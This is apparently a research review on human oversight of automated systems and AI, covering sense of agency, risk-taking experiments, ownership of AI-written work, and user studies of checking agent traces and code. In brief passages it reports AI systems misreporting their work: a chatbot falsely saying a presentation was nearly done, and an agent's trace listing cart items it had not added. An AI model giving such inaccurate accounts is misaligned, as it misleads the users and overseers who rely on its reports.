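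Each group had only 14 people, and nobody measured their sense of agency, so this is not strong evidence against the idea. People with the most automated aid did skip more of the checks for the most complex faults, mainly checks that required them to change something in the system and watch what happened. Their aid normally controlled the system for them, so they may have felt less in charge or got out of the habit of doing it themselves.

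Better experiments would change one possible cause at a time. The table lists three changes to the circuit-board task and how each would probably affect how many of the robot's missed defects people find.

| Change to the task | If complacency is the cause | If loafing is the cause | If weaker agency is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first see the robot make mistakes on other boards | Rises | Rises | Little change |
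| People know that their own finds will count separately | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| People choose where the robot scans first, with its reliability unchanged | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The third change is the most relevant to whether a sense of agency affects checking. Researchers would have to confirm that the change increased people's sense of agency. They would also have to compare it with a similar choice that had no effect on the robot, because making any choice might keep people alert.

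The problem may also be worse outside the laboratory. The participants had all studied human factors, so they may have known more than most people about over-reliance on machines, and they knew that researchers were recording their work. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes Onnasch as expecting people to lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback than in a 90-minute experiment. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

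A factory could act before the cause is clear. Airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images so that screeners find targets more often. A manufacturer could slip boards with known defects into the batches that the robot has passed. Inspectors would then find defects more often, see that the robot's approval is not a guarantee, and know that someone could score their work. They might also feel that their checking makes a difference. Because this changes several things at once, it would probably improve inspection whichever explanation is right, but it would not help researchers choose between them.

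## Taking risks and following through when a machine shares the decision

The circuit-board experiment counted the defects people missed but did not measure how much agency they felt. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, measured agency and behaviour in the same people, although the behaviour was risk-taking rather than checking. In their experiments, automation lowered both people's sense of agency and their risk-taking. They conclude that the loss of agency caused the drop in risk-taking, but their evidence for this is mediation analysis, a statistical method that can give the same result when agency has no effect on risk-taking.

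### Pumping a balloon by hand and by machine

Chen and Zhang adapted a standard test of risk-taking, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each pump inflates an on-screen balloon and earns the participant a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable point, and a burst balloon earns nothing. Unlike in the game with Cozmo, no second player can step in. The main measure is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

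The analysis of the first experiment included 55 students. Each balloon could burst anywhere from the 2nd to the 45th pump. Students inflated some balloons by hand, with one key press per pump. With other balloons, they pressed a key once and the computer kept pumping every 0.3 seconds until they pressed the spacebar. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

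If every bursting point was equally likely, students would have earned the most on average by stopping after 22 or 23 pumps, so automation seems to have made them too cautious.

The two versions also require different actions: by hand, participants must press a key to take each further risk, while with the computer the risk grows until they act to end it. In *Control Alters Risk-Taking*, Karsh, Haklay and colleagues (2021) varied how effective people's actions were in balloon tasks where acting either raised or lowered the risk. In both kinds of task, people acted more when their actions were more effective. Karsh and colleagues conclude that a high score may reflect motivation to act rather than a taste for risk. This could explain Chen and Zhang's first experiment, but it does not easily explain the other two, in which the computer did all the pumping.

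### Who starts the balloon

The second experiment, with 43 students, varied only how the inflation began. The computer then pumped ten times a second until the student stopped it. After each balloon, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control of the inflation.

| Automation | How the inflation began | Agency rating | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Student pressed any key at any time | 5.12 | No significant difference from low |
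| Low | Student pressed a set key at any time | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| Medium | Student pressed a set key within two seconds of a prompt | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| High | Computer started by itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |

Automation had a large effect on agency (partial eta squared 0.39) and a smaller one on pumps (0.13). Agency rose most between low and no automation, but pumps did not rise significantly there, as one would expect them to if agency were driving the risk-taking.

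At ten pumps a second, the difference in pumps between high and low automation also amounts to students pressing the spacebar only about 0.12 seconds earlier. This could have happened without any change in their willingness to take risks, if they were slightly less ready when the computer started the balloon or if the inflation seemed to last longer.

If the result does reflect agency, it fits poorly with the idea that weaker agency leads to poor oversight. The students' main job was to stop an automatic process before it failed, and they stopped it sooner when they felt less in control. However, the balloons gave no sign of when they would burst, so stopping early did not show that the students had noticed a fault.

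### A warning before the burst

The third experiment, with 51 students, added a warning that flashed on the screen when the balloon reached 45 to 55 per cent of its capacity. Chen and Zhang varied the warning's reliability by changing how often it did not appear, and told students before each balloon how likely a warning was.

| Chance of a warning | Agency rating | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.91 | 37.4 |
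| 50% | 3.72 | 34.6 |
| 20% | 3.46 | 32.5 |

Students felt more agency and took more risk when the system was more reliable. Partial eta squared was 0.32 for agency and 0.54 for risk-taking, measured in pumps.

But students could also use the warning to estimate when the balloon would burst. A student who saw it at the 30th pump could work out that the burst would come between about the 55th and the 67th, and could safely carry on for a while. Having this information would make people go further and would probably make them feel more in control, even if neither change influenced the other.

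### How mediation analysis divides an effect

Mediation analysis splits the effect of automation into a part that goes through agency and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is the change in agency that automation produces, and *b* is the change in behaviour associated with a one-point increase in agency when automation stays the same. The indirect effect is the product of *a* and *b*. This simple version assumes that both relationships are linear and that *b* is the same with and without automation.

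In a hypothetical example, automation lowers agency ratings by 2 points, and each extra point of agency is associated with 1.5 more pumps. The indirect effect through agency is −2 × 1.5 = −3 pumps. If automation lowers pumping by 4 pumps in total, the direct effect is −1 pump, and agency appears to account for three quarters of the drop.

In their second experiment, Chen and Zhang found an indirect effect of −0.44 pumps for each step up in automation (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.36). They call the mediation complete because the direct effect was not significant. That claim is too strong, because the interval for the direct effect, −0.10 to 0.34, includes effects almost as large as the indirect one in the opposite direction. Their reported estimate of the direct effect, −0.001, may be a misprint, since it is not in the middle of that interval.

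In the third experiment, each step up in reliability had an indirect effect, through agency, of 0.55 pumps and a direct effect of 2.14. Even if the analysis is right, agency accounts for only about a fifth of the total effect, and the information in the warnings could explain much of the rest.

### Why randomising automation is not enough

The computer presented the different kinds of balloon in random order, so differences between them in agency or pumping are good evidence of automation's effects. But nobody randomly assigned students to feel more or less agency, so path *b* is only a correlation, and something else could produce it.

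Trust is one candidate. Suppose, in the invented example, that agency has no effect on pumping. Automation lowers people's trust in the set-up by 2 points, and each point of trust adds 1.5 pumps and 1 point on the agency rating. Automation also reduces pumping by 1 for an unrelated reason. The analysis would then give the same figures as before, including an indirect effect of −3 "through agency", even though making people feel more in control would not change their pumping.

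Workload could have the same effect. Someone who has to watch for a prompt may both feel less in control and stop early to be safe. Measuring trust and workload would help only if the measures were accurate and nothing else affected both the feeling of control and the decision to stop.

Students also rated their agency after each balloon, so the risks they took could have influenced their ratings. Someone who let a balloon grow large and stopped it in time earned more money, and may have felt more in control for that reason. Similarly, in the balloon game with a second player, people felt more in control when they lost fewer points.

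Finally, the mediation analysis pooled the unexploded balloons from all the students. Some students may tend both to give high ratings and to pump a lot, which would strengthen path *b* even if neither tendency affects the other. Treating many balloons from one student as separate cases also makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Changing the feeling of control directly

A better test would change people's sense of agency while holding everything else constant, then check whether their risk-taking changes. *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026) reports laboratory experiments that come closer to this. A delay between action and outcome made people less certain and less willing to take risks, but did not alter their sense of agency. Changing how predictable the outcomes were affected sense of agency, perceived predictability and risk-taking together. Imaizumi suggests that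 perceived predictability may matter more for risk-taking than sense of agency does. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a short conference abstract, but it is consistent with the results of the warnings experiment.

An older experiment with 100 people, *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*, distinguished the illusion of control from risk taking even more clearly. People who could choose their gamble had a stronger illusion of control but took no more risk. Physically handling the gambling device led people to take more risk, but the illusion of control did not explain the increase.

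By contrast, Ashby (2026), in *Sense of agency and decision making*, predicts that more agency increases risk-taking because it activates more of the brain's dopamine neurons. Ashby acknowledges that the prediction needs more rigorous tests, partly because accepting more risk is hard to distinguish from making more decisions. For example, gamblers at a casino dice table placed more bets of every type when they threw the dice themselves.

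In this theory, agency increases as people get better at predicting the effects of their actions. Predictability is therefore part of agency rather than a rival explanation, so the disagreement with Imaizumi is partly about definitions. The disagreement still matters to designers, because they can make a machine more predictable without giving its user more control, or give the user more control without making the machine more predictable.

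### Goals that an AI wrote

Risk-taking in the balloon task lasts a few seconds. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) followed people for two weeks after a more personal decision, which an AI had made for half of them. First, 470 US adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The other half received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word.

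| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of wording, scored by another AI (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt authorship (0–100) | 94.9 | 35.8 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The quality score measured whether goals were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and human raters agreed with the AI's scores on a sample of 90. The difference in ownership was 1.38 standard deviations. The last row covers the 332 people who returned after two weeks and reported what they had done. Similar proportions of each group returned, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the gap. However, people may have felt more pressure to claim progress on goals they had set themselves.

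Random assignment determined who received AI-written goals, so receiving them probably did reduce follow-through. The claim about ownership again depends on a mediation analysis. Chi and colleagues estimate that ownership accounts for 32 per cent of the effect on action, with an indirect effect of 0.41 on their model's scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.81). The interval only just excludes zero, and a significant direct effect remained.

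This study has an advantage over the balloon experiments because participants rated their ownership before they could act on a goal, so acting on it cannot have raised the rating. Chi and colleagues call the causal direction unambiguous, but a third factor could still have affected both the rating and the action.

The most obvious alternative explanation is how well the goals suited the person. Someone who already goes running may write a goal about running, feel that it is theirs and act on it the next day. An AI that knows them only from a short reflection might suggest learning Spanish, which they neither identify with nor want to do. They would report low ownership and do little, even if ownership itself had no effect on what they did. People did rate the AI-written goals lower on whether they reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 against 6.30 out of 7).

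Researchers could separate authorship from fit by having everyone write their own goals and then having an AI reword half of them without changing the content, so that only the source of the final wording differs. This would also test Chi and colleagues' advice that designers let the AI refine a user's draft instead of writing the goals itself.

The study also addresses agency only indirectly, because its analysis tested ownership as the mediator, and felt authorship is closer to a judgement of agency. Follow-through is also different from oversight. Participants could not edit or reject the AI's goals, so not acting on an unsuitable goal may have been their only way to overrule it.

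### Who gets the blame for a team's mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member was an AI system than when it was a colleague. If people feel less ownership of what an AI produces, they might instead be expected to blame the AI. In four studies with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant more for the employee.

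In some studies they imagined being the employee themselves, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Study | Whom participants judged | With AI | With colleague | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
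| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to a human working with an AI than to one working with another person, including when they were judging themselves. They took slightly less than half of the blame when they shared the task with a colleague, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves, but about half or somewhat more when they shared it with an AI.

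The scale makes it hard to say why. Participants had to assign themselves any responsibility they did not give to the AI, so they may not have felt more responsible. They may only have thought it odd to blame software as much as a colleague. Separate ratings for each team member would distinguish these possibilities.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they see the AI as having less freedom to choose. In the second study, pairing the employee with an AI raised the employee's responsibility rating by 12.15 points, which their mediation analysis divides into a direct effect of 6.82 and an indirect effect of 5.33 through perceived autonomy. But participants rated autonomy after assigning blame, so they may have adjusted those ratings to fit the blame. The study also asked only about other people's responsibility, so it does not show why participants blamed themselves.

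The studies were not preregistered, and no participant made a real loan decision. Still, the result agrees with the electric-shock experiment, in which people claimed more responsibility for orders that a robot carried out. Neither result contradicts the finding that people feel less agency when they act with a machine, because a loan officer could accept the blame for an AI's decision and still feel that she had little influence over it.

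Expecting to take the blame might give her a reason to check the AI's work more carefully. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test this, because their participants learned of the mistake only after the audit and had no applications to check.

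## Feeling ownership of code and text written with AI

Developers who work with AI can be in a similar position to that loan officer. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who asks a language model for a new feature, skims the changes and approves them. One line divides by zero, which makes a university's enrolment program fail and prevents a student from enrolling. The developer might still say "my code" because she requested it, approved it or has to repair it, although the model wrote the faulty line.

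People tend to look after what they regard as theirs. If that holds for AI-written work, someone who feels little ownership of it will read it less closely and miss more mistakes. Several recent studies have measured how much ownership people lose when they work with AI, but the effect of this loss on checking has received far less attention.

### Three measures of ownership

Researchers use three main measures when the joint product is code or prose.

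| Measure | What participants report | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership | How far the work feels like theirs, averaged over several items | 1–5 or 1–7 |
| Share claimed | The percentage of the work they consider their own | 0–100 |
| Authorship credit | Whom they would name as the author | Steps from "me alone" to "the AI alone", or free text |

*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) measured felt ownership of short stories with four items: personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Participants' answers to the four items were consistent enough to average (Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum).

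Responsibility may not belong in an averaged ownership score when the product is code. Camargo describes a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt that code was less theirs as the AI contributed more, but stayed about as willing to be accountable for software in actual use. Unlike a weak short story, which does no harm, a broken enrolment system has to be fixed by someone, even if they don't feel it is theirs.

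The percentage of a work that people claim as their own partly reflects who produced it. A student who pastes a complete solution from ChatGPT and claims none of it may be reporting where the code came from, regardless of how they feel about it. Authorship credit also depends on custom, since people know who usually signs a letter or a program.

### Signing a postcard that an AI wrote

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) described people who claim authorship of AI-written text without feeling that they own it. Thirty participants produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a card by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, and accepted a single GPT-3 card unchanged. They uploaded each card to a website with an empty field for the author. Afterwards they marked whom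 each text should belong to, on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (AI).

Participants mostly judged that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI. But for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most of the others signed with their own name.

The two answers can differ because a signature shows a friend who is sending the greeting as well as who chose the words. Some participants saw the AI as a tool for saying what the writer wanted to say, and some thought readers would be offended to learn that it had helped. Others pointed out that people have long paid ghostwriters. In a second experiment, 96 people received cards supposedly written by an AI or by a person called Sasha, and the gap between ownership and declared authorship was larger for the cards attributed to Sasha.

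Signing was also easy in this experiment, because no friend ever received the card. People might be more careful about signing a job application or a safety report. Even so, a name on a document or a code change is poor evidence that the person named feels it is theirs.

Editing a card gave participants a greater sense of control than choosing or accepting one, but it did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. Changing 30 words may not be enough to make a text of 100 to 200 words feel like one's own. After accounting for the method used, ownership rose by only about 2 points for every 10 points of felt control.

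### Students programming with ChatGPT

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) used all three measures in one experiment. They assigned 59 computer science students to work with either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off, and analysed data from 55 of them. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. Automated tests graded the code. Students then reported their sense of ownership and answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

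| Measure | With ChatGPT (29 students) | Without AI (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Average working time | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall score, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of code claimed as their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| Felt ownership (1–5) | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Claimed sole authorship | 2 students | 13 students |

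Students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs in less time than students without AI, but remembered less about them. Immediately after submitting, 48 per cent of the ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 per cent of the students without AI. The gap was about the same two days later, so the ChatGPT users had apparently taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

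Bergh and Vassar interpret the lower recall and lower ownership as signs of the same disengagement. That is plausible, but the students with ChatGPT also spent about a third less time on the tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shorter exposure from that of shallower thinking. It also does not show that feeling less ownership makes people remember less.

The percentages students claimed varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, so the average of 44.6 per cent probably describes few of them. Fifteen of the 29 pasted the instructions or starter code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not report ownership separately for these two groups, so the drop may come mainly from students who had not written the code.

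These students were much more willing to credit the AI than the people who signed postcards. Only two claimed sole authorship. Sixteen would acknowledge ChatGPT or list it as a secondary author, and eleven would make it a co-author or the main author. The questionnaire listed these intermediate options, whereas the postcard website had only an empty field. Students also know that universities expect them to disclose help. The gap between ownership and authorship therefore seems to depend a good deal on how and where people are asked to give credit.

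The experiment did not measure how carefully students checked ChatGPT's code. Several students who lost marks had not given ChatGPT the full instructions or the starter code, and they evidently submitted the result without fixing what was missing. But students without AI submitted more faulty code overall, and nobody tested whether the students who let errors through felt the least ownership.

### When the agent also writes the specification

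A student can reasonably read through a chatbot's solutions to three short exercises, but coding agents, which edit files, run tests and save their own changes, can produce far more. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with such agents.

The course used spec-driven development, a method meant to keep people in control. Someone first writes a specification of what the program must do and how to check that it does, and the agent then writes code to match. But the agents also added at least 69 per cent of the 277 specifications, and one student's entire request was "you can write the spec".

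Of the 36 students, 33 answered a survey. They credited themselves with a median of 50 per cent of the ideas but only 20 per cent of the code. About half said that the code reflected their ideas, but only 27 per cent agreed that it was truly theirs, and only a third said the same of the specification. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports a similar division in teams that build software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language. These teams attributed ownership to whoever had defined the intent and guided the work, even though the AI carried it out.

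Ideas are a weak basis for overseeing code, though. Of the students, 58 per cent could not explain every part of their program to a colleague, and 55 per cent could not modify it without the agent. Seventeen felt responsible for its defects, but six of them could not have changed the code without the agent.

Pinto and colleagues looked at which activities were associated with feeling ownership, but did not test any way of restoring it. Students felt more ownership when they had read more of the agent's code before saving it (a correlation of 0.43) and when they attributed more of the ideas to themselves (0.37). The researchers could also compare partners within 14 pairs by how many changes each had saved. The partner who had saved more felt more ownership in ten of the pairs, but did not know the code significantly better. Because both partners worked on the same project, differences between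 projects cannot explain this result.

A few students also described ways of staying in control, such as approving every saved change, writing part of the code by hand, or making the agent ask before it decided anything. These methods are worth testing in an experiment, but the only evidence for them so far is that some students found them helpful.

Measures of the agents' involvement taken from the repositories had no significant relation to ownership. Most of them, such as the share of changes the agent had made, were the same for both partners, so they could not explain why one felt more ownership than the other. The percentages of the code that students said they had written do not measure how much they typed. Among the 15 students whose saved changes declared who had written the code, the percentage claimed was unrelated to the share of changes in which they declared having written any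 by hand (a correlation of 0.02). Some may have counted directing the agent as writing.

The size target makes the course unusual. All three teams that reached it used generated filler that their applications never ran, and in one of these projects the real program was only 742 lines long. Students also blamed the target and the deadline for their lack of review. People might feel more ownership of the code, and read it more thoroughly, if the project were small enough for two people to read.

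### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel controlled how much people contributed, so their experiments come closer to testing what restores ownership. In the first, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one story themselves and, for each of the other three, wrote a prompt of a set length for GPT-3.5.

| What participants wrote | Ownership (1–7) | Similarity of prompt to story (0–1) | Writing time |
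|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 | 5.3 minutes |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 | 3.9 minutes |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 | 8.4 minutes |
| The story itself | 6.29 | 1 | 9.5 minutes |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, so the story was closer to what the person had in mind. Choosing the direction had likewise raised people's ratings in the ghost game. But in a second experiment with 34 people, prompts of 200 to 250 words produced no more ownership than prompts of 150 to 200 words, and at every prompt length people reported much less ownership than they did for stories they wrote themselves. The longest prompts in the first experiment also saved only about a minute compared with writing the story.

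Few people would accept a compulsory 150 words, so Joshi and Vogel designed a submit button that users must hold down for longer if their prompt is short:

holding time = maximum delay × (1 − words written / 150)

One type of submit button has to be held down longer for shorter prompts. With a maximum of 20 seconds, a 15-word prompt requires an 18-second hold and a 135-word prompt requires 2 seconds, while prompts of 150 words or more go through at once. In an experiment with 156 people, prompts averaged 77 words with this button and 35 with an ordinary one. Raising the maximum to 60 seconds made no further difference. Many people held the button instead of writing a longer prompt.

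A follow-up to that experiment measured ownership, which the original had not. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), 29 people used an ordinary button, the hold-down button, and a slider that they had to move up and down repeatedly to submit a short prompt. Median ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the hold-down button and 47.5 with the slider. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase could come from getting used to the task.

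Length was not the main reason for the increase. When the interface also suggested details to add, another 30 people wrote prompts of about 150 words with the hold-down button and the slider, compared with 35 and 49 words without suggestions, but they did not feel significantly more ownership. Across both experiments, how mentally demanding people found the task best predicted their ownership. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story because moving the slider had felt like work. But moving a slider doesn't give people more influence over a story or more knowledge of it, so feeling more ownership for this reason would be unlikely to help them find a mistake.

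Neither paper measured how well people reviewed the text. Participants could read the finished story, but they did not have to correct it, and it contained no planted errors. Longer prompts could still improve checking, regardless of ownership, because they give people more details to compare the story with. For example, someone who specified that the grandfather gives the girl a dog will notice if he gives her a cat, which would not be an error if the prompt were only "girl, grandfather, pet".

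### Why people keep using AI that makes mistakes

People may keep using AI for work they care about even if it reduces their feeling of ownership. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They found that people kept using AI where they felt it increased their agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's life and surroundings, which is much broader than the sense of having caused a particular event. One participant credited AI with advancing her career, and another with helping him judge whether the clinicians treating his son were good.

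These gains often mattered more to people than errors did. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that it was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her achieve far more in her life overall.

A person can therefore feel that AI makes them more capable while feeling little ownership of any particular thing it writes. The study cannot show how common this is, because it did not measure ownership of individual products. It also recruited only daily users, so anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake was missing. (Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells such systems.)

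People who keep using an AI tool after it makes errors are not necessarily careless. A medical student in the study laughed off a chatbot's invented investment figure and said he had never trusted it. Someone with that attitude might check every number or might simply put up with wrong ones, but Beacock and colleagues did not measure which.

### Whether less ownership means less checking

None of these studies shows that people read, test or correct AI output less because they feel less ownership of it. The correlation between reading and ownership in Pinto and colleagues comes closest, but it relies on students' own estimates of how much they had read, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the 36 correlations the researchers calculated. The reading also came before the survey, so it could have created the feeling of ownership rather than the reverse.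 Confident programmers felt more ownership too, and may have read more because they could follow the code. A student short of time might both read less and feel less ownership of the project.

Some students did not fit the pattern. One had read none of the code but felt it was theirs because they had supplied the ideas, chosen the technologies and guided the AI.

The experiment with AI-written goals links ownership to later behaviour, but not to checking. Feeling ownership could even make checking worse if people are reluctant to look for flaws in work they see as their own.

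A direct test would need two people for each piece of code. One writes a specification, and the other studies it until they know it equally well. An agent then writes the program, the researchers plant faults in it, and each person reviews an identical copy. Both would know what the program should do, but the writer of the specification would presumably feel more ownership. If the writers read more and caught more faults, ownership would be the likely reason. If both groups did equally well, designers could focus on making sure reviewers understand the specification, whoever wrote it.

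## Checking the steps of AI agents

A computer-use agent works through websites and programs much as a coding agent works through files. If a user asks it for museum tickets, it opens a browser, finds the museum's site, picks a date, fills in the form and goes to the checkout. It chooses each step itself, so it can make mistakes the user did not foresee, such as picking the wrong date.

Users can oversee an agent at three points. Before it starts, they can edit or approve its plan and limit what it may access (steering). While it works, they can watch, take over the browser or approve particular actions, such as a payment (real-time monitoring). Afterwards, they can review the result and the trace, the agent's record of its steps in text and screenshots (post-hoc auditing). Passi and Singh use these terms in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society.

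### Pizza, tuna and aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with the computer-use agent Magentic-UI. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. None measured participants' sense of agency.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The trace showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

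In the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. The most common aquarium error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this error, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Someone who checks an agent's record instead of the website can miss any mistake that the agent has not detected.

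Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer or investigated only when something seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but still decided to trust it.

It was not always clear what counted as an error. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One of the three also received only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

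### Shorter versions of the trace

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would not bring guests to the museum. The researchers made these displays by hand, and the full trace remained available. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

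| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification gave the best results but took the longest. Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to find.

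Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading. Announcing a system's next action, as in the aircraft supervision task, could have the same weakness when the agent carries out a sensible step badly.

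On average, participants liked the full trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Users could select a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

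| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new interface but were not meaningfully more accurate. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

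The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so lower confidence was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

These results are tentative because the study was small. The time saved when rejecting wrong answers was 0.65 standard deviations, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 1.88.

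Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks marking requirements as met raised participants' confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A real agent that wrote its own checklist would have the same problem. Removing the ticks but keeping the links would show whether the ticks raised confidence. Future studies could also ask participants how much control they felt, since an interface that raises confidence without improving detection could increase felt agency too.

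### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. After each task, participants rated their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked, but not their sense of agency.

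They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did some checking of their own. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task that had a silent defect.

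| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The largest drop was between doing any extra check and doing one that fitted the task, so telling people to check more would probably not help much. In the second half of the session, after participants had seen how their first three programs had performed, they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent in the first half. The proportion who did an extra check stayed at about 92 per cent. They had become better at choosing checks and understanding the results, perhaps partly through practice.

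Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference is weaker evidence for slow, careful checking than it seems, because fixing a defect also takes time.

Programming skill could explain why silent defects go unfixed without involving agency, since feeling more responsible for the code would not teach a beginner which test to run. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent.

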